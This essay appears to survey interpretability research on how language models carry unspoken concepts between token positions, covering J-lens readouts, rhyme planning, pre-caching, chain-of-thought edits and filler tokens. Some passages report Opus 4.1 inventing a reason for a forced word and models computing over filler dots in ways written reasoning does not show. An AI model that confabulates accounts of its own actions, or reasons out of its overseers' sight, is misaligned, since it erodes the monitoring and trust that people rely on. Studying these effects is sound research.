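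The post-trained Sonnet 4.5 also represented something about trying to avoid a thought. Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five of the readout at some copied token in 93% of trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. The researchers point out that the instruction itself might produce these words, whether or not the model has failed to follow it.

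A model may need to represent a concept to avoid it. In a separate test, the model read a sentence that hinted at a country, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name a different country. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the lower workspace layers made the model name France by mistake about five times as often. With the vector removed, the model could still name France almost as well as before when asked which country the sentence described.

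### Does each copied word read the prompt again?

Attention heads at "ook" could have obtained "citrus fruits" by attending to the prompt, either to the phrase itself or to a later prompt token that already carried its information. Or they could have attended to an earlier copied word, such as "painting", whose state already held the concept. In that case, the copied words would have passed the concept from the prompt to "ook".

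The readouts are compatible both with copying from "painting" and with calculation at "ook". Suppose "painting" holds "nine" at layer 50 and "seven" at layer 60. Heads at "ook" could copy "nine" starting at layer 51 and "seven" starting at layer 61, so "nine" would appear before "seven" even without any calculation at "ook". The same order would appear if the model did the calculation at "ook", using the expression in the prompt.

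The ordering rule limits one extreme version of the relay, in which each copied word receives the concept only from the word immediately before it. The concept would then have to climb at least one layer per token, so at the twentieth token of the reply it would first appear at least 19 layers higher than at the first token. If the concept began at the same layer throughout a long sentence, such a chain would be impossible. A relay with a single stop would still be possible, because every later word could read the concept directly from the first copied word, using only one extra layer.

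Some evidence suggests that positions don't simply pass the concept along. In Gemma, the concept was strongest at words such as "the", "of" and "in", where it could plausibly have been the next word. For example, in "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". This pattern would make sense if the query at each position affected how much of the concept its heads retrieved, though it does not show where they retrieved it from. The states after "the" may also contain many candidate nouns, including the concept.

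Gurnee and colleagues found a similar unevenness when they gave the model two unspoken tasks at once. When the two concepts were fruits and farm animals, both appeared at "ook" and neither at the next word, "on". With fruits and the arithmetic problem, fruits appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". Over many trials, when one of two concepts was among the top ten words at a token, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that compared separate prompts. For a concept and an arithmetic answer, the figure was only 9%, against 29% in the control. If the copied words relay fruits past "on", the relay must either skip that position or carry the concept through it in a form the lens doesn't detect.

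Lindsey suggests that some heads may attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and so spread the concept to every later position. An instruction or a reward might strengthen this effect by marking certain tokens as worth attending to. Such heads would probably use both routes, since the copied words become earlier tokens once the model has written them.

#### A blocking experiment

Attention knockout during generation could separate the two routes. In the "aquariums" prompt, the sentence to copy comes before the instruction about the word. The causal mask prevents the sentence's tokens from attending to that instruction, so they can't contain the concept. Researchers could therefore block attention to everything from the instruction onward and still let the model look up the sentence.

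Researchers could supply the copied words themselves, so that the text stayed the same, and measure the concept at a late word such as "wall". They could then apply the design that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used for the changed word in safety questions, but block access at every layer. The source would be the instruction and the rest of the prompt after it, the possible relay would be the earlier copied words, and "wall" would replace the final position. If the concept remained at "wall" when access to the instruction was blocked, but disappeared when access to the copied words was blocked, those words would be relaying it.

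Swapping cached states would avoid the damage that knockout can cause. Researchers could let the model copy "The old painting hung" with citrus fruits in the instruction, then replace the cached states of the instruction and everything after it in the prompt with those from a prompt about farm animals, leaving the cached states of the four copied words unchanged. Animal words in the readout at the next position would show that the concept had come directly from the prompt, and fruit words would show that it had come from the copied words. The swap would also show whether the model relies more on one route when both are available, which a knockout can't do.

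### Planning a rhyme

An unspoken concept may also concern the reply itself. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readouts during the count included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the reply. Tracking progress depends on what the model has already written, but writing rhyming verse requires it to plan ahead, choosing the words in the middle of a line so that the line can end in a rhyme.

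*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found representations of "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these representations there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

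Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly in the J-lens experiments. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" already appeared in the readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped its representation for that of "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the representation of the rhyme influenced a word the model wrote before the rhyme.

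The two interventions support different conclusions about the route. The swap of "fight" for "light" was applied at every position, including the one that produced "coming". The model might therefore work out the rhyme again at each word from "night" in the first line, without a plan stored at the line break. The change to "rabbit" was applied only at the line break. As with prompt-only injection, it could reach later positions only through the cached states or the words the model went on to write.

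Those words already reveal much of the plan. Once the model has written "Prepared to face the morning", a reader can guess "light" from the text alone. The model could have used the plan only to choose "morning", and then found the rhyme from the text. To measure what the plan at the line break adds, researchers would have to change the plan, keep the words in between fixed, and measure the probability of the final word. If those words were neutral, such as "And there he saw the", a large change in that probability would mean that the model reads the earlier plan at the end of the line, while a small change would mean that it chooses the rhyme again there.

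### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A language model's prediction at each position is scored only on the next token, so it isn't obvious why training would teach the model to prepare for later words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help with the next word but will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next word, which happens to be useful later too.

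In "The Colosseum is in", the model has to predict "is" at the position of "Colosseum". The information that the Colosseum is a single building helps with this prediction, and it is a breadcrumb if it also helps predict a later word. Knowing that the Colosseum is in Rome does little to help predict "is", so a model that retrieves the city at this position may be pre-caching it for a later word.

Training can produce pre-caching because the model uses the same weights everywhere and because later positions read earlier states. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i. The training signal is the sum:

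Σ over i, and over j ≥ i, of ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the position where the computation happens. The terms with j > i reward a computation at position i for its effect on a later prediction. A 64-token text has 2,080 terms, of which 2,016 are of the second kind.

Wu and colleagues trained a model without the second kind of term, which they call myopic training. The model can still attend to earlier positions, and it still learns which information to take from them because the researchers count the key and value matrices as part of the later position's computation. But training doesn't teach it to compute anything at a position solely for later use. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus a normally trained model's loss, so a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

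#### A task that requires preparation

The researchers first tested the method on an artificial task. At each position, the model received a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which was on with probability p. The model had to output x_n unless the switch was on, in which case it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers.

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10x_n) at every position in the first layer and adding the ten stored results in the second. Without stored results, the second layer has to compute all ten sines from the raw numbers at once, which is much harder for a network of this size.

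The table shows the loss divided by p. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Chance that a stored value is never needed | Loss with normal training | Loss with myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The normally trained models solved the task, and the myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. Linear probes found sin(10x_n) in the normal model's states after the first layer. The probes couldn't have calculated it from x_n themselves, because the two are almost uncorrelated. In the first row, the model would never need nine out of ten of these values but still computed them. So a transformer can learn to prepare information it will probably not use.

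Wu and colleagues also found signs of pre-caching in multiplication with filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens placed before an answer. The filler positions give the model more places to compute, but myopic models may be unable to benefit from them because they never learn to compute anything there for the answer.

#### Ordinary text and larger models

On ordinary text, the gap was much smaller. The researchers trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the normal model gave the correct token a probability about 13% higher on a geometric average. A third model, which could use only the current token, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, even though it had never learned to prepare anything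 for later.

The gap could be small even if the model gave up a lot of accuracy on the next word, as long as it gained about as much on later ones. To check, the researchers trained another model to predict only the next word while reading the earlier states of the finished normal model. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the normal model's. So the normal model seems to give up very little accuracy on the next word for the sake of later ones.

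Both differences are averages over all tokens. A gap of 0.12 could come from a slight disadvantage on every token, or from a disadvantage of 1.2 on every tenth token and none on the rest. Rhymes and the results of calculations are rare in ordinary text, so a model could depend heavily on pre-caching for them without much effect on the average. Passages of 64 tokens also give a model little opportunity to prepare for much later tokens.

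Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. The researchers compared normal and myopic training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest. The models had already been pretrained normally before the researchers trained them further on 10 million passages. A larger model may have had more pre-caching to unlearn, and part of its loss could reflect an incomplete adjustment to myopic training. The trend is still plausible, but it can't be extended to current models, which are far larger and have had extensive post-training.

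*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines this question using individual features in Gemma 2. Each feature is a direction in the model's states, and the paper gives it a high score if the model probably learned it through pre-caching. The paper then fits a linear map that uses the current state to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. At every distance, the map relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly serve the next word, although it should rely on pre-cached features most if they are what makes later tokens predictable.

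The paper presents this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It does show that being able to predict later words from a state doesn't prove the model has a plan. But the map, like any probe, measures what an outsider can extract from a state, not what the model later uses. In the artificial task, the model needs each stored sine, but a single one is a poor predictor of any later output because the model has to add ten of them. A correlation across all features could also miss a small group that the model uses for planning.

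The planned rhyme doesn't fit clearly into either category. Representing "fight" at the line break would be pre-caching if it helped only at the end of the line, but the swap changed "coming" to "morning", so the planned word also helps to choose the words before it. A myopic model might learn to represent it for that reason alone. The fruits in the copying task are stranger because they help with neither the next word nor any later word in the sentence. Representing them may be a learned behavior that is useful when a prompt names a topic for the reply to discuss.

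### A forced word and an earlier intention

If the states before a word contain a plan for it, the model could check at a later position whether the word matches the plan. Lindsey tested this by giving the model a sentence and writing an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models normally called it an accident.

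Lindsey reran the same conversation and injected the vector for "bread" into the states before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The test used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each answer disowned the word. Answers disowning the word dropped most for Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed some effect. A separate check measured whether the model could still transcribe the original sentence under injection, in case the vector had overwritten the text.

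The text was the same with and without the injection, so the effect at the start of the answer must have come through the cached states, as in the prompt-only experiments. When Lindsey instead injected the vector into the question after the forced word, it had no similar effect, so a general increase in thoughts about bread isn't enough to explain the result.

Lindsey proposes that the model compares the forced word with what it had been about to say. Certain attention heads could form a query from the forced word and match it against keys that encode the earlier prediction. The injection worked without changing the text, so the model can't have relied only on rereading the sentence to judge whether "bread" was a likely reply.

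The result doesn't show when the model makes the comparison. It could do so while answering the question, by attending to the states before "bread". Or it could do so at "bread", store whether the word was surprising or expected, and read only that stored result when answering. Researchers could test this by keeping the injected states before "bread" but restoring the normal cached states at "bread" and at every token between it and the answer. If the model still accepted the word, it would have to be reading the earlier states directly.

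It's also unclear whether those states contain an intention. The vector comes from the moment before a model starts to talk about a concept, so it may well resemble a plan to say the word. But it could also make bread seem part of the subject of the conversation, so that the word "bread" looks less like an accident. Injecting a related concept, such as "oven", would help to distinguish these possibilities, because it would make bread relevant without being a plan to say "bread".

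The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway up Opus 4.1. Injection at two thirds of the depth, which worked best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect here. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities use different mechanisms. The ordering rule could explain why depth matters. If the heads that make the comparison are in the layers just above the middle, they can't read anything that enters the stream higher up.

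A model can also represent a conflict with a forced word without mentioning it in its output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs, then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared prominently in the J-lens readout, much more so than when the forced choice matched the model's preference. In 88% of cases, the model still went on to argue for the forced option. The readout doesn't show whether the model compared the choice with an earlier state or worked out its preference again at that position.

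## Information written out as text and read back

In the forced-choice trials, a choice that the researchers wrote into the reply usually determined which option the model then defended. Written words can have this effect partly because they re-enter the model at the first layer, so every layer can process them.

### A two-step question answered silently and in writing

Suppose a ten-layer model has to complete "The capital of the country where Osaka is located is", and needs six layers at "Osaka" to identify the country and then five layers to find the capital. If it answers without first writing out the country, the ordering rule lets later positions read "Japan" only from layer 7 on, which leaves four layers for a step that needs five. Biran and colleagues corrected this kind of timing failure by back-patching.

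If the model first writes "Osaka is in Japan", layers 7 to 10 only have to copy the country to the position of "in" and turn it into a word. "Japan" then becomes the input to layer 1 at the next position. When the model continues with "and its capital is", attention heads at "is" can attend to "Japan" starting in layer 1, so the model can use all ten layers to find Tokyo.

Real models often have more layers than such questions need. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, for the capital of the country where a given city is located. At the city's last token, after layers 8, 12 and 16, replacing the part of the state that encoded the country with that of another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. A simple readout could also identify the country at the prompt's last token from layer 12 on, but replacing the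 whole state at that token had no effect through layer 20, so the model was not using that copy.

*MicroLens* (2026) reports the same division for US states. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the word "Dallas", and making similar swaps for other cities, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Swaps at the last token did so in at most 8%. For the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model could turn the concept into a word at that position, but it did not look up the capital. If it had continued writing, the next position could have used "California" from the first layer.

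A model may have too few layers to finish a multi-step calculation without writing down intermediate values. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, to multiply numbers and to find the best path through a grid. When it had to answer directly, it struggled to multiply two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, its accuracy was nearly perfect. In a version of the grid task that gave each intermediate value its own special token, linear probes at the preceding position could recover the value only from about layer 20 onward. If the next step needs a similar number of layers, the remaining eight are too few, but writing the value down makes all 28 available. The value may exist earlier in a form that the probes miss, in which case more than eight layers would remain.

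### How much one token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 entries can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits of storage, about 3,860 times as much.

A token would carry the full 17 bits only if every vocabulary entry were equally likely. A word with a probability of 90% carries about 0.15 bits. If the model always picks the most probable word, the earlier text determines each word, so writing the word adds no information in this sense. It still gives the early layers a result they would otherwise have to compute.

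The storage figure for a state is even further from what a model can use. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training a single input vector until a language model could reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens from it. But an optimizer found that vector, and a model's layers don't normally produce such vectors. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up, found that models lose capabilities when they work from a crammed vector, even if they can reproduce the text perfectly.

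A model may also store something and then make little use of it. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, studied the keys and values that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B store for instructions such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They trained a separate reader with access to these stored entries but not to the description of what the boxes contained. The reader learned to recover a box's contents from its name, so the entries already held that information. The original models mainly used the same entries as an address for finding the contents elsewhere.

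The J-lens gives a rough estimate of how much of a state a model could put into words. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. Specifying 25 words from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 340 bits, which would fit into 20 tokens. This estimate ignores how strongly each vector is active and everything the lens fails to detect, but it is far below 65,536 bits.

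Text can in theory hold more information per token than a model can reliably read. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the facts an AI agent had to remember in one benchmark would theoretically fit into 7 to 17 tokens. The most compact wording that a model could read reliably took about 20 tokens for each component of those facts.

#### What the written word leaves behind

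Suppose the top-layer state gives "Japan" a probability of 60% and "Korea" 40%. If the model then writes "Japan", the word itself gives the next position no information about the 40% for "Korea". *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this loss as a basic feature of written reasoning.

The loss applies only to what returns to the bottom of the network, because the cached keys and values at the position that produced the word can still affect what follows. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) shows this with a model choosing a number when any choice would be acceptable. A small change to an MLP's output just before the answer left the first digit as 1, but the complete answer could be 17 or 15. Because the two runs differed only in the cached keys and values for layers 30 to 35 at the position before the digit, exchanging all of these necessarily reproduced the other run's continuation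 exactly. Exchanging the keys and values for smaller groups of layers could restore 17, but no single group was enough to produce 15.

So the second digit depended on the written "1" and on a state that the "1" didn't contain. Written text can carry only limited information, but the model can always use such states as well.

### Written steps and the J-lens form of a concept

If a model can use written steps in place of some of its internal states, removing concepts from those states should affect it less when it writes the steps out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test of this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. At every position, in each of a range of layers, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the state's component along them. They left in place the vectors for any words among the unmodified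 model's ten most likely next tokens.

Removal across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions to nearly zero but left multiple-choice tests such as MMLU almost unaffected. On GSM8K, the removal hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance substantially less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to carry in J-lens form.

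The rule that exempts likely next words from removal probably contributes to the difference. When the model is about to write an intermediate result such as 42, that number is likely to be among its top ten next tokens, so the researchers don't remove it. In a direct answer, 42 isn't a likely next token, so they can. This is consistent with their interpretation, because written steps turn an intermediate result into the next word. But the researchers remove different concepts in the two conditions. Written solutions also give the model several chances to correct a mistake. Removing the intermediate result even when the model is about to write it would show how much of the advantage depends on the exemption.

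### Changing a written step

Researchers can test whether later words depend on a written result by changing the result and letting the model continue. Zhu and colleagues did this with long multiplication. To calculate 8,493 × 7, the model first multiplies 3 by 7, writes 1 and carries 2. It then calculates 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, so the next digit is 5, and it ends up with 59,451. When the researchers changed the written carry from 2 to 4, the sum became 67 and the model answered 59,471. The digits 3 and 7 were still in the text, but the model used the altered carry instead of recalculating it.

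The model didn't always use the digits it had written. In a problem where one step multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit the model wrote, but it still gave the correct result for the whole step. It had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, instead of collecting the digits it had just written.

This model had been trained on one fixed format, so its behavior may not carry over to others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on problems it had solved correctly. Jia and Mu altered one step of each solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which they count as following the altered step.

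| Problems | Normal accuracy | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows differ in the kind of edit as well as in difficulty, since the GSM8K edits changed numbers and operators while the others changed statements. But task difficulty seems to matter more than the kind of edit. Changing statements in GSM8K still gave a figure of only 6.5%, while changing numbers in a set of multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard gave 64.5%. The 40.9% may be somewhat too high, because human annotators judged that some of the wrong answers in BIG-Bench Hard did not come from the altered step.

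Where Gemma ignored the edit, it must have obtained the right result from the question or from earlier steps, including their cached states. The states after the edit could not have preserved the original result, because the model computed them all from the altered text. Gemma can evidently work out the result again on easy problems, but it is less likely to manage this on hard ones, where it relies more on what it has written.

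#### A wrong answer after correct reasoning

A wrong final line can affect a model's answer much more than a wrong step. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models complete GSM8K solutions in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. The models then had to give their own answer.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct last line | Accuracy with a wrong last line | Repeated the wrong answer |
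|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The larger models resisted the wrong line better, but Garcia gave the three smaller models a more emphatic wrong ending. Resistance therefore grows less cleanly with size than the table suggests.

In a separate experiment, Garcia independently varied the reasoning and the last line, which states the answer. Qwen3-8B answered 98.7% of problems correctly when the reasoning was wrong and the last line was right, but only 35.3% when the reasoning was right and the last line was wrong. When a result is already in the text, this model mostly copies it rather than repeating the calculation. An experiment that damages the end of a solution may therefore measure where the answer is written instead of where the model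 computed it. Damaging the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was present, but by only 4 points when it had been removed.

A wrong answer in a model's written reasoning can override evidence in the prompt. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions about several passages. It kept the passages in the prompt but replaced the correct answer in the model's reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage. This made 40 to 58% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model's size. Deleting the most relevant reasoning step made only 5 to 11% wrong, because the model could still return to the passages and had no wrong answer to copy.

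Some models can correct errors in the text they read back. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), models continued partly written solutions that contained arithmetic errors. When one solution gave a wrong result for "$7 less than $40", some models generated text describing the number as a typo, recalculated it as $33 and reached the right answer.

### When the text and the internal states disagree

Changing a word in the text also changes the states at that word and after it, so these experiments don't show whether the model follows the written word or the states. Merin tested this with small problems such as b = 3 + 2, a = 1 + b, to which Qwen2.5-7B responded "b = 5, a = 6". Merin left the written 5 in place but changed the part of the state at the 5 that encoded the value of b. The model's answer for a changed to match in 81% of pairs. At later positions, the model has access to the 5 only through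 the states at the 5's position, so changing them in this way was almost bound to work.

Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, concluded that models compute results such as b only while writing their reasoning, not before they start. Merin tested this by replacing whole states in the prompt from layer 12 upward, either at the end of the equation for b or at the last prompt token. When the written reasoning repeated the equation, the replacement did not change the written value of b in any of 40 pairs. The model must have worked from the repeated equation in its own text.

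In a shorter format that did not repeat the equation, replacing the state at the end of the equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part of that state that encoded the equation's last digit, the 2 in 3 + 2, changed the written b just as often. When that digit was held constant, replacing the part that encoded b changed the written b in 2% of pairs. The model was mostly reading the number from the prompt rather than a sum it had already computed.

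When the model had to answer without writing any steps, Merin replaced the states at all five positions between the equation and the position that produced the answer. In pairs designed to test whether b traveled on its own, this changed the answer as predicted in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88 to 90% when Merin replaced the states at the equation's digits. The rate was 8% in another set of pairs, so the five positions may still weakly relay something that depends on b. For this task, at least, the prompt mainly supplies the numbers and the model does the sum later.

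An outdated cache can create the opposite conflict, between new text and old states. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) examines what happens when a value in the prompt changes after the model has processed it. Updating only the cache entries for that value had almost no effect on the model's decision, because the model followed a conclusion it had already drawn from the old value and stored at later punctuation marks and line breaks. When the text included an update with the new value, the model followed it, whether or not the update included an instruction to disregard the old one.

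The hidden states at written words may also contain useful information that the words don't express. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied single states from written GSM8K solutions into runs where the model answered the same question directly. Some of these states led to the correct answer even when the written solution was wrong. States from mid-to-late layers worked best, and those at verbs and names led to correct reasoning more often than those at numbers and symbols. This shows that the states contained information that the model evidently did not use in the original run.

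### Which sentences later reasoning depends on

Long reasoning contains hundreds of sentences, and changing them one by one says little about how they depend on each other. Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used three measures of a sentence's influence:

- **Resampling.** They let the model rewrite its reasoning 100 times from the start of a sentence. They then compared the final answers when the new sentence had a similar meaning to the original with those when it had a different meaning. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second gave the same answer, for example, the sentence would matter a great deal.
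- **Attention patterns.** They looked for heads that repeatedly concentrate on a few earlier sentences, using kurtosis to measure how uneven each head's attention was. They called these receiver heads. A sentence scores high if it gets a lot of attention from receiver heads at sentences well after it.
- **Attention suppression.** They blocked attention to one sentence and measured how much the predicted tokens of each later sentence changed. This shows which later sentences depend on it.

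Different receiver heads usually focused on the same sentences. Disabling them lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads did, so their attention probably helps the model reach correct answers. Many of the most influential sentences, which the researchers call thought anchors, set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

None of the three measures isolates the text route. Resampling changes both the words and the internal states at those words. Suppression prevents later positions from reading anything at the sentence, including word identities in the first layer and unstated conclusions in higher layers. To separate the effect of the words from that of the internal states, researchers could keep the sentence unchanged and replace only its middle-layer states with those from another context. If later sentences stayed the same, they would depend mostly on the words.

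### Extra positions without informative words

Written reasoning gives a model useful words and more positions, while filler tokens, such as a row of dots, provide only the positions. A dot's token vector contains no intermediate results, so filler can't carry a result from a late layer back to the first. The ordering rule therefore limits the number of successive steps just as it does without filler.

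Early tests found little benefit from filler text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, and its answers did not improve. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on reasoning that the model could carry out in parallel. When the training reasoning was instead adapted to each problem, as ordinary written reasoning is, filler did not help on the longer problems.

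Some newer models benefit without any such training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite results by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. They also tested two large open-weight models, with filler between the question and the answer.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
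|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Find a letter in a name the model must work out | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, ordered numbers or the alphabet helped about equally, so the gain doesn't come from what the tokens mean. Scrambled sequences did worse, perhaps because they are harder for the model to ignore. Filler before the question didn't help, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

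When the prompt included filler, attention from the answer position to the question in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3 fell from 15.8% to 3–4%, while 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions themselves attended to the question. To test whether the filler passed information from the question to the answer, Brauer and colleagues took problems such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" and swapped the cached keys and values at the filler dots with those from a problem that used a different fact but added the same number. With 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs and became the model's answer in 13% of cases. The low percentage suggests that the model also used information from outside the dots.

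The logit lens shows how filler and written steps differ. In the chain of equations, each value depends on the one before. With 25 dots, the values appeared in successively higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered without filler, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, and the next calculation could start again from the lowest layer. The comparison covers one task and combines 500 problems, so individual problems may work differently. But it fits the ordering rule and suggests that the dots made the same sequence of steps more reliable without allowing a longer one.
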